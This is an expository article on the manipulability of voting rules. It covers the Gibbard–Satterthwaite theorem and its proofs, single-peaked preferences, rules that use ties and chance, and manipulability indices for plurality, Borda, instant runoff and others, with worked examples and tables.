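4. Arrange the alternatives in a circle and take the m neighbouring pairs. Their weights lie in a space of only m − 1 dimensions, so after rescaling they cancel out. Now compare a ranking that follows the circle, broken at the pair whose weights vary least, with its reverse. On each of the other m − 1 pairs, the difference between the two rankings is at least 1/λ of that pair's full range. The broken pair must cancel all of this within its own range, which is the smallest. So (m − 1)/λ ≤ 1, and K ≥ m − 2.

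Berker and colleagues found this proof through repeated interactions with the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, and then rewrote it for clarity.

Both conditions on the rule are necessary. A dictatorship has leverage 0 but is not anonymous. A rule that applies Borda to only three fixed alternatives has leverage 1 however large m is, but the other alternatives can never win. The theorem does not rule out rules whose leverage grows with n more slowly than plurality's, for example as √n, but whether a reasonable one exists is an open question.

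### Borda's low leverage and its bad reputation

Leverage needs no utilities, because a winner at least as high in the voter's order is at least as good for her under any utilities that fit the order. It also needs no assumption about how likely each profile is, but it describes only the worst profile. For example, plurality's leverage is 151 for the 303 senators. When they split into three parties of 101, however, one honest copy is better than the lie for a senator whose favourite is death, because the copy elects death.

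The measure also requires available voters who share the manipulator's whole ranking or are at least willing to submit it. It is of no use to her if these voters have all voted already or if she cannot buy extra votes.

The results also do not carry over to groups. Suppose two voters have the orders cbade and edbac. Among these five alternatives, they agree only that b is better than a, so equal numbers of copies of their ballots cancel out in every other head-to-head contest. Berker and colleagues construct an election around these two voters in which a wins under Copeland's rule no matter how many pairs of copies are added. Yet the two voters could elect b without any copies by both ranking it first.

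The ranking of rules is the most surprising result because theorists have long considered Borda unusually easy to manipulate. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, calls this one of the main criticisms of the rule. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* supports the criticism by showing which restrictions on voters' preferences make Borda strategy-proof under any tie-breaking. Among domains that satisfy a richness condition, only those consisting of a single ranking and its rotations, such as abc, bca and cab, do so.

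Simulations support this. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, compared eight rules and found instant runoff the least vulnerable to strategic voting and Borda among the most vulnerable. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, reports that earlier studies also consistently found instant runoff better at resisting manipulation than other classical rules. By leverage, however, instant runoff is close to the worst rule and Borda is the best in large electorates.

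These findings are compatible because they count different things. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, scores a rule by the share of profiles at which some group of voters could gain. That share doesn't measure what honest allies could have achieved instead. The earlier burying example, in which a voter with the order abc faces two bac ballots, counts against Borda but not against plurality, under which she cannot change the winner. But under Borda, one more honest abc ballot would help her as much as lying, since a would tie b at six points and win the tie-break.

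Leverage compares a lie with honest votes, so a rule can have high leverage because its honest votes have little effect. Under plurality, the lone senator's lie moved a single vote to banishment, and it was worth 151 honest ballots only because those ballots gave banishment nothing. Under Borda, every honest ballot supports each alternative against all those ranked below it, so allies help a voter's second choice beat her third as well as helping her favourite. Borda's critics are right that lies can be powerful under the rule. With ten alternatives, one untruthful ballot can help one candidate against another as much as nine truthful ones, the voter's own and eight copies.

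A rule that looks safe by another standard can also do badly in this comparison. The *omninomination* rule, which returns every alternative that somebody ranks first, resists manipulation by cautious voters who do not know how ties will be broken. But suppose one voter has the order abc, all the others submit cab, and ties go to b, then c, then a. The rule elects c. The first voter can get b elected by ranking it first. Adding copies of that voter's honest ballot never changes the winner, because c still beats a on the tie-break, so the leverage is infinite.

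Borda does not do badly on every measure of manipulability. In *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari studied strategic action by small groups and found that Borda is the least susceptible positional rule when there are three candidates, while plurality does poorly for any number of candidates.

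## Which single-winner rules can no voter manipulate?

Under plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, some voter can gain by misreporting at some profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to every resolute rule that accepts every strict ranking from every voter and has at least three possible winners. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a *dictatorship*, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the possible winners wins at every profile.

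A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator gets her favourite by telling the truth and nobody else's ballot has any effect. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restated the theorem to say that any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, dictatorial, or limited to at most two possible outcomes. This holds whether or not the ballots allow ties.

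The theorem guarantees only that *some* voter can gain. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* describes a version of plurality for three voters in which voter 1's first choice gets 1.5 points and each of the others' first choices gets one. Voter 1 can never gain by misreporting. If the other two agree on a first choice, it wins whatever she does, and if they disagree, the alternative she ranks first wins. The other two voters can sometimes gain. Suppose voter 1 submits cba, voter 3 submits abc, and voter 2's true order is bac. If voter 2 is truthful, his last choice, c, wins with 1.5 points. If he submits abc, a wins with two.

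The theorem also does not establish how many profiles give some voter an opportunity to manipulate. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues answered that question with a quantitative version of the theorem.

### A proof for two voters and three alternatives

With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 profiles and 3³⁶ possible rules, or about 150,000 trillion. Most are absurd, and a short argument rules out those that ignore unanimous agreement.

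Under a strategy-proof rule, any alternative that can win must win whenever all voters rank it first. This property is called *unanimity*. To see why it holds, suppose x wins at some profile, and we change the ballots one at a time to reach another profile where all voters rank x first. If x stopped winning at some step, a voter whose true order is the new ballot at that step would rank x first and could make x win by submitting the old ballot instead. This cannot happen under a strategy-proof rule, so x still wins at the end.

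Unanimity fixes the winner at 12 of the 36 profiles, which leaves 3²⁴ possible rules, or about 282 billion. Only two of these are strategy-proof, and each makes one of the two voters a dictator. The proof below follows Bonanno's but starts from a different profile so that the two cases mirror each other.

Any ballot could be a voter's true order, so at each step we can ask whether a voter with that order would gain by submitting a different ballot. Let voter 1 submit abc and voter 2 submit bac. If c won, voter 1 would gain by submitting bac, because both voters would then rank b first and b would win. So the winner is a or b. Suppose it is a. We can then derive the winners at all the other profiles one by one.

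| Step | Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner | Who would gain if another alternative won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | bca | a | If c won, voter 1 could submit bac and get b. If b won, a voter 2 with the order bac could submit bca and get b instead of a. |
| 2 | acb | bca | a | Voter 1 could submit abc and get a. |
| 3 | abc or acb | any | a | A voter 2 with the order bca, who likes a least, could submit the ballot that elects something else. |
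| 4 | bac | cba | b | If c won, voter 1 could submit abc and get a. If a won, voter 2 could submit bca and get b. |
| 5 | bca | cba | b | Voter 1 could submit bac and get b. |
| 6 | bca | cab | b | If c won, a voter 2 with the order cba could submit cab and get c instead of b. If a won, voter 1 could submit cab and get c. |
| 7 | bac | cab | b | Voter 1 could submit bca and get b. |
| 8 | bac or bca | any | b | A voter 2 with the order cab, who likes b least, could submit the ballot that elects something else. |
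| 9 | cab | bca | c | If b won, voter 1 could submit abc and get a. If a won, voter 2 could submit cab and get c. |
| 10 | cba | bca | c | Voter 1 could submit cab and get c. |
| 11 | cba | any | c | If a won, voter 1 could submit bca and get b. If b won, a voter 2 with the order bca could submit that ballot and get b instead of c. |
| 12 | cab | any | c | Voter 1 could submit cba and get c. |

Whatever voter 1 ranks first wins, so voter 1 is a dictator. If b had won at the starting profile instead, we could swap the two voters and the names a and b throughout, and the same twelve steps would prove that voter 2 is the dictator.

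Step 4 requires a third alternative. By this step, voter 1 can always elect a. When the ballots are bac and cba, both voters prefer b to a, so a cannot win. Nor can c win, because voter 1 prefers a to c and could manipulate by electing a instead. So b wins, even though voter 2 prefers c to b, and voter 1's control over a has extended to b. This argument fails with only two alternatives, where a voter can control one without controlling the other.

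### More voters

Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, presents a proof by Arunava Sen that adds voters one at a time. It begins with a two-voter proof for any number of alternatives. To get from two voters to three, take a strategy-proof and unanimous rule f for three voters and tie the first two together, so that they always submit the same ballot:

g(Q, P₃) = f(Q, Q, P₃).

The rule g has two voters, the pair and voter 3, and it is unanimous. It is also strategy-proof. Suppose the pair's true order is Q and both members switch to Q′. We can make the switch one voter at a time, and neither change can produce a winner ranked higher in Q, because each is a misreport by a single voter under f. So either voter 3 or the pair is a dictator for g.

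Suppose voter 3 dictates g and ranks a first, but f elects some other alternative b at (P₁, P₂, P₃). Then a wins whenever the first two voters submit matching ballots. The next step depends on how P₁ ranks a and b.

- At (P₁, P₁, P₃) a wins, and voter 2 could get b by submitting P₂. Her true order there is P₁, so P₁ must rank a above b.
- At (P₁, P₂, P₃) b wins, and voter 1 could get a by submitting P₂. Her true order is P₁, so P₁ must rank b above a.

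Both cannot be true, so voter 3 dictates f as well.

Suppose instead that the pair dictates g. If we hold voter 3's ballot fixed, f becomes a strategy-proof rule for voters 1 and 2. It is also unanimous, because if the two share a first choice, either can get it by copying the other's ballot, so strategy-proofness requires that it already wins. One of the two is therefore a dictator, though which one may depend on voter 3's ballot. Suppose voter 1 dictates when voter 3 submits R, and voter 2 dictates when voter 3 submits R′. Take alternatives a and b with a above b in R, and let voter 1 rank b first and voter 2 rank a first. If voter 3's true order is R, a truthful ballot elects b, but submitting R′ elects a, which voter 3 prefers. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the same voter must dictate whatever voter 3 submits. The same construction extends the result from three voters to four,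 and so on.

Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, works in the other direction, from the whole electorate down to one voter. A group is *decisive* if an alternative wins whenever every member of the group ranks it first. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive. Ninjbat singles out one member of any decisive group of two or more, and supposes that she and everyone outside the group rank a first and b last, while the rest of the group rank b first and a last. He shows that a or b must win. If b wins, the rest of the group have elected it even though everyone else ranks it last, and this can be shown to make them decisive. If a wins, a longer argument shows that the one member is decisive by herself. Either way there is a smaller decisive group, so we can repeat the argument until the group has one member.

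The theorem can settle questions about rules that would be tedious to check by hand. One of Bonanno's exercises has fourteen voters and five alternatives. If voters 1 to 5 all rank the same alternative first, it wins. If they don't, but voters 6 to 10 all rank the same alternative first, that one wins. Otherwise the Condorcet winner among voters 11 to 13 wins, or voter 14's favourite if there is none. The rule is unanimous and has no dictator, so by the theorem some voter can manipulate it. For example, suppose voters 2 to 5 rank b first, voters 6 to 10 rank c first, and voter 1 likes a best, b second and c last. If voter 1 votes truthfully, c wins, but she can make b win, which she prefers, by ranking it first.

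The remaining hope is to give up one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Two possible winners

When there are only two alternatives, a and b, no voter can manipulate majority rule with a fixed tie-breaking order. A voter who prefers a has only one untruthful ballot, ba, which moves her vote from a to b. If a would have won with her truthful ballot, she already had her favourite. If b would have won, it still wins. The same reasoning applies to a voter who prefers b.

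The argument also covers *quota rules*, which elect a if at least q voters prefer it and b otherwise. A two-thirds requirement for changing a constitution is strategy-proof in this sense, although it favours the status quo. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2024) cites as a classical result that quota rules are the only non-manipulable rules for two alternatives that treat all voters alike. Grossi shows that if the rule must also treat the alternatives alike, and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only such rule.

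With two voters and two alternatives, we can list every possibility. Bonanno counts sixteen rules, since each of the four profiles can have either winner. Six of the sixteen are strategy-proof:

- two always elect the same alternative, whatever the ballots;
- two are dictatorships;
- two have a default, electing a unless both voters rank b first, or the reverse.

Under each of the other ten rules, a voter can elect her favourite at some profile by ranking it last. The default rules are unanimous and have no dictator, so the theorem requires a third possible winner.

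Only the number of alternatives that can win matters, though voters may rank many more. If their rankings are strict, the alternatives that cannot win have no influence under a strategy-proof rule. Suppose a voter could change the winner from a to b by rearranging her ballot without changing the order of a and b. Then either this change or its reverse would be a profitable misreport.

When voters may be indifferent between alternatives, even a rule that no voter can manipulate can depend on how a voter ranks an alternative that can never win. In an example from Basile and colleagues, there are two voters, and only a and b can win. The rule elects b if voter 1 prefers b to a, or if voter 1 is indifferent between them but prefers c to both. Otherwise it elects a. Neither voter can gain by lying, because c affects the result only when voter 1 doesn't care whether a or b wins.

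The two possible winners must be fixed before anyone votes. Instant runoff also ends with a choice between two alternatives, but the ballots decide which two, and a voter can exploit this with the pushover tactic.

### Preferences along a line

The proof for two voters used all six rankings of three alternatives. If voters never have some of those rankings, parts of the proof can fail.

The best-known restriction is to *single-peaked* preferences, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. Each voter has a favourite point, her *peak*, on a line shared by all voters, and she prefers x to y whenever x lies between her peak and y. The condition does not restrict how she ranks alternatives on opposite sides of her peak. A voter whose peak is 5 must prefer 6 to 9, but she may prefer 9 to 4.

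With three alternatives, four of the six rankings are single-peaked. With ten, only 512 of the 3,628,800 are.

The *median rule* elects the middle one of the voters' reported peaks. Suppose three committee members must choose a budget from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, and their true peaks are 2, 5 and 9. The median is 5, so the member whose peak is 5 has nothing to gain by misreporting. If the others report truthfully, the member at 2 can only raise the result and the member at 9 can only lower it, which moves it further from their own peaks.

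| True peak | Reported peak | Reported peaks in order | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0, 5, 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 5, 9, 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 2, 5, 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0, 2, 5 | 2 |

The member who wants 2 cannot lower the budget by exaggerating, because the median stays at 5 whenever she reports a peak of 5 or less. If she reports a peak above 5, the budget rises. Her option set runs from 5 to 9, and 5 is the best of these for her. The option set of the member who wants 9 runs from 2 to 5.

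By contrast, a member could manipulate a rule that chooses the average of the reported peaks. Truthful reports give 16/3, or about 5.3. If the member who wants 2 reports 0 instead, the average falls to about 4.7, which is closer to what she wants.

The proof is the same for any odd number of voters. Suppose a voter's peak lies to the right of the median. If she reports another peak at or to the right of the median, the median stays where it is. If she reports one to the left of it, the median either stays or moves left. If it moves, the old median lies between her peak and the new median, so by single-peakedness she prefers the old one. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to a voter whose peak lies to the left of the median.

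The median peak also beats every other alternative head to head. Voters whose peaks are at the median or to its left all prefer it to any alternative on its right, and they form a majority. By the same argument, a majority prefers it to any alternative on its left. So with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, there is always a Condorcet winner, and the median rule elects it.

Other rules are also strategy-proof here. One is to elect the lowest reported peak, because a voter with a higher peak can only move the result further down, away from that peak. Hervé Moulin described the whole family of these rules in 1980, and the median is its most natural member.

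All this depends on the voters' true preferences being single-peaked. The earlier voter with the order acb, who put the middle alternative last, could gain under the median rule by submitting cba. Not every restriction on preferences allows new strategy-proof rules. In *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, Campbell and Kelly (2015) considered only those profiles at which no alternative is unanimously preferred to another. They found that if at least three alternatives can win, only dictatorships are strategy-proof on these profiles.

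### Profiles that have a Condorcet winner

The median rule may be strategy-proof because it elects the Condorcet winner, which many profiles have without being single-peaked. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, proved that electing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof on the set of all profiles that have one, if the number of voters is odd and there are at least three alternatives. They also proved that, among rules on this set under which every alternative can win, it is the only one that is both strategy-proof and non-dictatorial.

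No voter can manipulate this rule. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when a voter is truthful, but she prefers y to x. Then x beats y even though she ranks y above x. Her truthful ballot already gives y as much support against x as any ballot could, so x still beats y whatever she submits, and y cannot become the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for a group whose members all prefer y to x.

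Moulin's other rules can be manipulated on the larger set. Suppose a, b and c lie on a line in that order, two voters rank b first, and the third has the order cab. The rule that elects the lowest peak then elects b. If the third voter submits abc instead, the rule elects a, which she prefers to b. In both profiles, b is the Condorcet winner.

An even number of voters complicates matters. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if both rank the same alternative first, so neither can change her first choice without leaving the permitted set. Even a rule that elects voter 1's *second* choice is then strategy-proof. If her true order is abc, the rule elects b. Her only other permitted ballot is acb, which would elect c, her last choice.

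Nurmi reports a later theorem by Campbell and Kelly that covers most electorates with an even number of voters, provided the rule also treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike.

The serious objection is that a misreport can create a cycle and so take the profile out of the permitted set, as in Mayer's example with Copeland's rule. Nurmi points out that the theorem leaves out this kind of manipulation. Choosing the winner more carefully when there is a cycle would not help. Campbell and Kelly report that however we extend the Condorcet rule to all profiles, there is a profile with a Condorcet winner at which some voter can gain by a misreport.

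Whether a ballot keeps the profile inside the permitted set depends on the other ballots, so a voter cannot tell from her own ranking alone whether she may submit it. With single-peaked preferences, she only needs to know the order of the alternatives along the line.

### Rules that may return ties

According to *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021), the assumption that a rule always returns exactly one winner has drawn perhaps the most criticism. Such a rule cannot always treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally, as the example with ballots ab and ba showed. With three alternatives, the problem can arise even when the number of voters is odd. If the ballots are abc, bca and cab, renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. A rule that treats voters and alternatives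 equally therefore has to return all three alternatives.

If a rule can return a set of winners, whether a voter gains depends on how she compares sets. As before, an *optimistic* manipulator compares sets by their best members, and a *pessimistic* one by their worst.

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for these voters. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each is the sole winner at some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain, there is a voter whose first choice is always among the winners. If the rule is resolute, that voter is a dictator, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows. If the rule treats all voters alike, every voter's first choice is always among the winners.

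Neither an optimist nor a pessimist can manipulate the omninomination rule, which returns every voter's first choice. An optimist who votes truthfully always finds her favourite in the set. A pessimist who votes truthfully adds only her favourite to the other voters' first choices, and no other ballot would remove any of those. But if 302 senators ranked acquittal first and one ranked death first, the result would be a tie between acquittal and death.

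Peter Gärdenfors proved a different result in 1976, which also covers rules that may return ties. As Nurmi presents it, a rule is manipulable if it treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The theorem requires that voters can be indifferent between alternatives. When all rankings are strict, Gärdenfors found two rules of this type that no voter can manipulate. If there is no Condorcet winner, one returns every alternative, and the other returns every alternative to which no other is unanimously preferred.

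How well these rules resist manipulation depends on how voters compare sets of winners. Suppose the true orders are acb, bca and cab. Here c beats both rivals by two votes to one, so it wins alone. If voter 1 submits abc, the majorities form a cycle and both rules return {a, b, c}. This is a gain for voter 1 if she is an optimist, because her favourite, a, is now among the winners, but a loss if she is a pessimist, because her last choice, b, is too. Under Gärdenfors's way of comparing sets it is not a gain, since the new set adds one alternative she likes better than c and one she likes less.

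Jerry Kelly proposed an even more cautious comparison, in which a voter gains only if everything in the new set is at least as good for her as everything in the old one, and something in the new set is strictly better than something in the old one. Brandt and colleagues note that several attractive rules are strategy-proof in this sense when preferences are strict. One is the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it head to head. When voters may be indifferent, these rules become manipulable, and the rules that remain strategy-proof have to be indecisive. For example, if each alternative can win alone at some profile, then a strategy-proof rule's winners must, at some profile, include an alternative that loses to every other head to head.

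The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a rule that can produce ties once we add any tie-breaking order, provided that at least three alternatives can win and nobody dictates. Nurmi objects that the theorem applies directly to very few rules in use, since most can produce ties, but an election for one office must have one winner. In the example with acb, bca and cab, alphabetical tie-breaking turns the tie that voter 1 creates into a win for a, her favourite. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to study whether a rule with ties is manipulable without considering how the ties are broken. If a lottery breaks them, the rule's real outcomes are lotteries.

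### Rules that use chance

Gibbard's 1977 paper studies rules of this kind, which use the ballots to assign each alternative a probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule if she raises her expected utility by misreporting her ranking. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do this under any utilities that fit her ranking.

The simplest example is *random dictatorship*, which draws one ballot at random and elects the alternative at the top. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants her favourite at the top. With the orders abc, bac and cba from the plurality example, each alternative wins with probability 1/3 if all voters are truthful. If voter 3 values c at 10, b at 9 and a at 0, her expected utility is then 19/3. It falls to 18/3 if she submits bca, as she did under plurality.

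Another strategy-proof method draws two alternatives at random and lets the majority choose between them. A misreport can change the result only if the voter has reversed the two drawn alternatives, and then only by replacing the one she prefers with the other. For the same three ballots, b wins if the pair is a and b or b and c, and a wins if the pair is a and c. So b wins with probability 2/3, a wins with probability 1/3, and c never wins.

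Gibbard called both schemes unattractive and proved that no strategy-proof scheme is much better. Every strategy-proof rule of this type picks from a set of simpler rules at random, with fixed probabilities. Each simpler rule either lets only one voter affect the result or restricts the result to two fixed alternatives. A strategy-proof rule that involves no chance must be one of these simpler rules, which gives a new proof of the 1973 theorem.

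A modest efficiency requirement narrows the choice further: an alternative must never win if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. The method that draws pairs violates this requirement. With four alternatives, it has a one-in-six chance of drawing c and d, even if every voter ranks both below a and b. When there are at least three alternatives, lotteries over dictatorships are the only rules that meet the requirement and that no voter can manipulate. One of these, random dictatorship, treats all voters alike because each has an equal chance of being the dictator.

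Random dictatorship can still give every voter a worse prospect than another available outcome would. Suppose one voter values a at 1, c at 0.9 and b at 0, while another values b at 1, c at 0.9 and a at 0. Random dictatorship elects a or b with equal probability, so each voter expects 0.5. Both would prefer c for certain, which is worth 0.9 to each. Gibbard proved that, with three or more alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery all voters would exchange for another must make one fixed voter the dictator.

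## How often can some voter gain, and by how much on average?

A rule with three or more possible winners and no dictator has at least one manipulable profile, but it might have only a few, and then voters would rarely have reason to lie. The *Nitzan–Kelly index* measures how common such profiles are. It is the share of all profiles at which at least one voter is a manipulator:

NK = d / (m!)ⁿ,

where d is the number of profiles with a manipulator and (m!)ⁿ is the number of all profiles. A dictatorship has an index of 0. A rule that always elects voter 1's last choice has an index of 1.

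The index counts a profile once, however many voters could gain there and however much they would gain. Aleskerov and Kurbanov (1999), in *Degree of manipulability of social choice procedures*, and later papers by Aleskerov's group added finer measures, which Nurmi sets out:

- the share of profiles with exactly k manipulators, for each k from 1 to n;
- the shares of all possible misreports that give the voter a better winner, the same winner or a worse one;
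- the average gain in positions. This takes each voter's mean gain over her profitable misreports at a profile, or zero if she has none, and averages it over all voters and profiles.

### A count by hand

Under plurality with three voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, some voter can gain at 36 of the 216 profiles, as we saw, so the index is one sixth. At these profiles, the manipulators are the voters with the orders bca and cba. Both are present at 12 of the 36 profiles, and only one of them at the other 24.

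Each manipulator has five possible misreports, and the two that work are those that put her second choice first. Both move the winner from her last choice to her second, a gain of one position. There are 216 × 3 = 648 combinations of a profile and a voter, and the voter is a manipulator in 48 of them, so the average gain is 48/648, or about 0.07 positions.

Of the 3,240 possible misreports, 96 help the voter, 1,896 change nothing and 1,248 give her a worse winner. A voter who picked a misreport at random would be thirteen times as likely to hurt herself as to gain.

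The same count for the Borda rule and instant runoff gives the following results.

| | Plurality | Borda | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles with one manipulator | 24 | 42 | 24 |
| Profiles with two manipulators | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Nitzan–Kelly index | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.111 |
| Misreports that help | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Average gain in positions | 0.074 | 0.093 | 0.037 |

The index values agree with those that Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2011), in *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules*, obtained by computer.

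Borda is the most manipulable of the three rules by both the index and the average gain, but a random lie succeeds more often under plurality. Every manipulator under Borda has exactly one ballot that works. For example, if her order is abc and the other two voters both submit bac, only acb elects a. Under plurality, a manipulator can fill the lower places on her ballot in any order.

### Published comparisons of rules

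Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, asked whether Borda deserved its reputation as an especially manipulable rule. With two voters and three alternatives, Borda with alphabetical tie-breaking is manipulable at 14 of the 36 profiles. Kelly generated 50,000 rules by choosing a random winner at every profile, and discarded any that had a dictator or fewer than three possible winners. On average, these rules were manipulable at about 31 profiles, and only one was manipulable at as few profiles as Borda. With three voters, Borda is manipulable at 51 of 216 profiles, while the random rules averaged 204 and the least manipulable of them had 184.

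Kelly acknowledged that this is weak praise, because nearly all random rules are also terrible in other ways. Restricting the sample to rules that treat voters alike barely changed the average, although 15 of the 50,000 rules then did better than Borda.

A very low index can also be a bad sign. With two voters and three alternatives, some non-dictatorial rule is manipulable at only two profiles. For three voters, the lowest number Kelly knew of was five, and Kelly printed the rule that achieves it to show how poor such rules are. Bednay, Moskalenko and Tasnádi (2018) argue in *Dictatorship versus manipulability* that removing manipulable profiles tends to bring a rule closer to a dictatorship, so they doubt that minimising the number of these profiles is the right goal.

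Bednay and colleagues also list index values for well-known rules with alphabetical tie-breaking, taken from the Aleskerov group's results.

| | 3 alternatives, 3 voters | 3 alternatives, 10 voters | 3 alternatives, 100 voters | 5 alternatives, 3 voters | 5 alternatives, 15 voters | 5 alternatives, 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.139 | 0.389 | 0.469 | 0.227 |
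| Borda | 0.236 | 0.241 | 0.083 | 0.691 | 0.465 | 0.206 |
| Copeland | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.056 | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.202 |
| Black | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.409 | 0.419 | 0.182 |

Borda is the worst of the four rules with three voters, but plurality is the worst by 100 voters. The order of Copeland and Black also reverses, and it does so in one direction with three alternatives and in the other with five.

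This explains some of the disagreement in the literature. Smith's *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions* (1999) used four measures and small numbers of voters and alternatives. It found Borda especially manipulable by a voter who knows everyone else's preferences, while rules built on maximin and on the uncovered set, which also relies on head-to-head majorities, were relatively immune. According to Nurmi's summary, Aleskerov and Kurbanov also found Borda among the worst rules for small electorates. They found that plurality was the worst for medium-sized ones and that Black's rule was the best over most of the range.

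As mentioned earlier, Saari judged Borda more favourably. According to Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, that judgement rests on a geometric model and, for single voters, holds with three alternatives but not with four. The table's lower figures for Copeland and Black don't contradict Saari, because neither is a positional rule. Smith's results don't contradict Saari either, because they come from small electorates.

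The index also depends on how ties are treated. Aleskerov and colleagues repeated their counts with rules that return all the tied alternatives, using several ways of comparing sets. For plurality with three voters, the index is 0 if voters compare sets by their best members first, because a three-way tie contains everyone's favourite. If they compare sets by their worst members first, it is 48/216, or 0.222, because at every three-way tie a voter can get her second choice for certain. Alphabetical tie-breaking gives 0.167.

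Adding one voter can change how the rules rank by manipulability. Copeland's index with three alternatives rises from 0.111 for three voters to 0.296 for four, because head-to-head contests can tie when there are four voters. Ivanov (2023) found in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures for the Case of Large Numbers of Voters* that as voters are added, plurality's index goes up and down in a cycle that repeats every three voters, and instant runoff's in one that repeats every six.

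Ivanov generated a million random profiles for each electorate size up to 10,000 voters, with three alternatives and ties left unbroken. In small electorates, the least manipulable rule was sometimes instant runoff and sometimes Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes every alternative with a below-average Borda score. Above 74 voters, Nanson's rule was the least manipulable under all four ways of comparing sets. On average, the manipulability index was about 1.4 times Nanson's for instant runoff, 2.2 times for Borda and 3.8 times for plurality.

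A rule with more manipulable profiles can still be harder to exploit by trial and error. Coombs' rule, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the most last places, has a higher manipulability index than instant runoff in Ivanov's large electorates. But in most of the smaller electorates that Aleskerov and colleagues studied, a smaller share of misreports succeeded under Coombs' rule than under instant runoff.

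### Why the index falls as the electorate grows

Under plurality, one voter can change the winner only if the two leading alternatives are tied or one vote apart. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of this is on the order of 1/√n, as in the even two-way contest considered earlier. For three alternatives with alphabetical tie-breaking, the index is roughly 1.47/√n. That gives 0.147 for 100 voters, close to the 0.139 in the table, and about 0.015 for 10,000 voters.

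Any given voter can gain even less often. When a narrowly beats b, only voters with the order cba can gain, and they are about one voter in six. With 10,000 voters, a given voter can therefore gain at only about one profile in 400. She gains one position at each of those profiles, so her average gain over all profiles is about 0.0025 positions, compared with 0.074 in the three-voter election.

Other rules show the same decline. Under one of Ivanov's ways of comparing sets, the index for instant runoff was 0.079 with 90 voters, 0.025 with 990 and 0.008 with 9,990. It fell to a little under a third of its previous value each time the number of voters grew about tenfold.

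### Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

These figures concern particular rules. Three theorems show that, when all rankings are equally likely, a rule's index cannot fall exponentially with the number of voters unless the rule is close to one that the original theorem allows.

The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different winners. In the earlier example of plurality with three voters, we would have to change the winner at 80 of the 216 profiles to get a dictatorship. To leave only two possible winners, we could replace c at the 56 profiles where it wins. The smaller distance is 56/216, or about 0.26.

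In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) choose a profile, a voter and a replacement for her ballot, all at random. In the three-voter plurality election, the replacement gives her a better winner with probability 2/81, or about 2.5 per cent. This is below the 3 per cent in the table because the replacement may be her truthful ballot. They proved that if a rule for three alternatives is at least ε away from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, this probability is at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule or the electorate.

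Their proof uses Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for ranking alternatives collectively. If random misreports almost never succeed under a voting rule, then where the voters rank c has almost no effect on whether a or b wins. Friedgut and colleagues use such a rule to construct a collective ranking method that compares any two alternatives using only the voters' preferences between those two, and that rarely produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem implies that this method is close to a dictatorship or almost always puts the same alternative at the top or the same one at the bottom. The original rule is then close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

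Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more alternatives for *neutral* rules, meaning rules that treat all alternatives alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition, which even alphabetical tie-breaking violates. They also measure ε as the distance from the set of strategy-proof rules, which does not include every rule with only two possible winners.

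| | Rules covered | Manipulable profiles, at least | Random misreports that succeed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | m = 3 | | Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n for neutral rules |
| Isaksson and colleagues | m ≥ 4, neutral | ε²/(10⁴ n³ m³⁰) | ε²/(10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | m ≥ 3 | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶) | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷) |

In the last two rows, the random misreport shuffles four neighbouring alternatives on the ballot instead of replacing the whole ranking.

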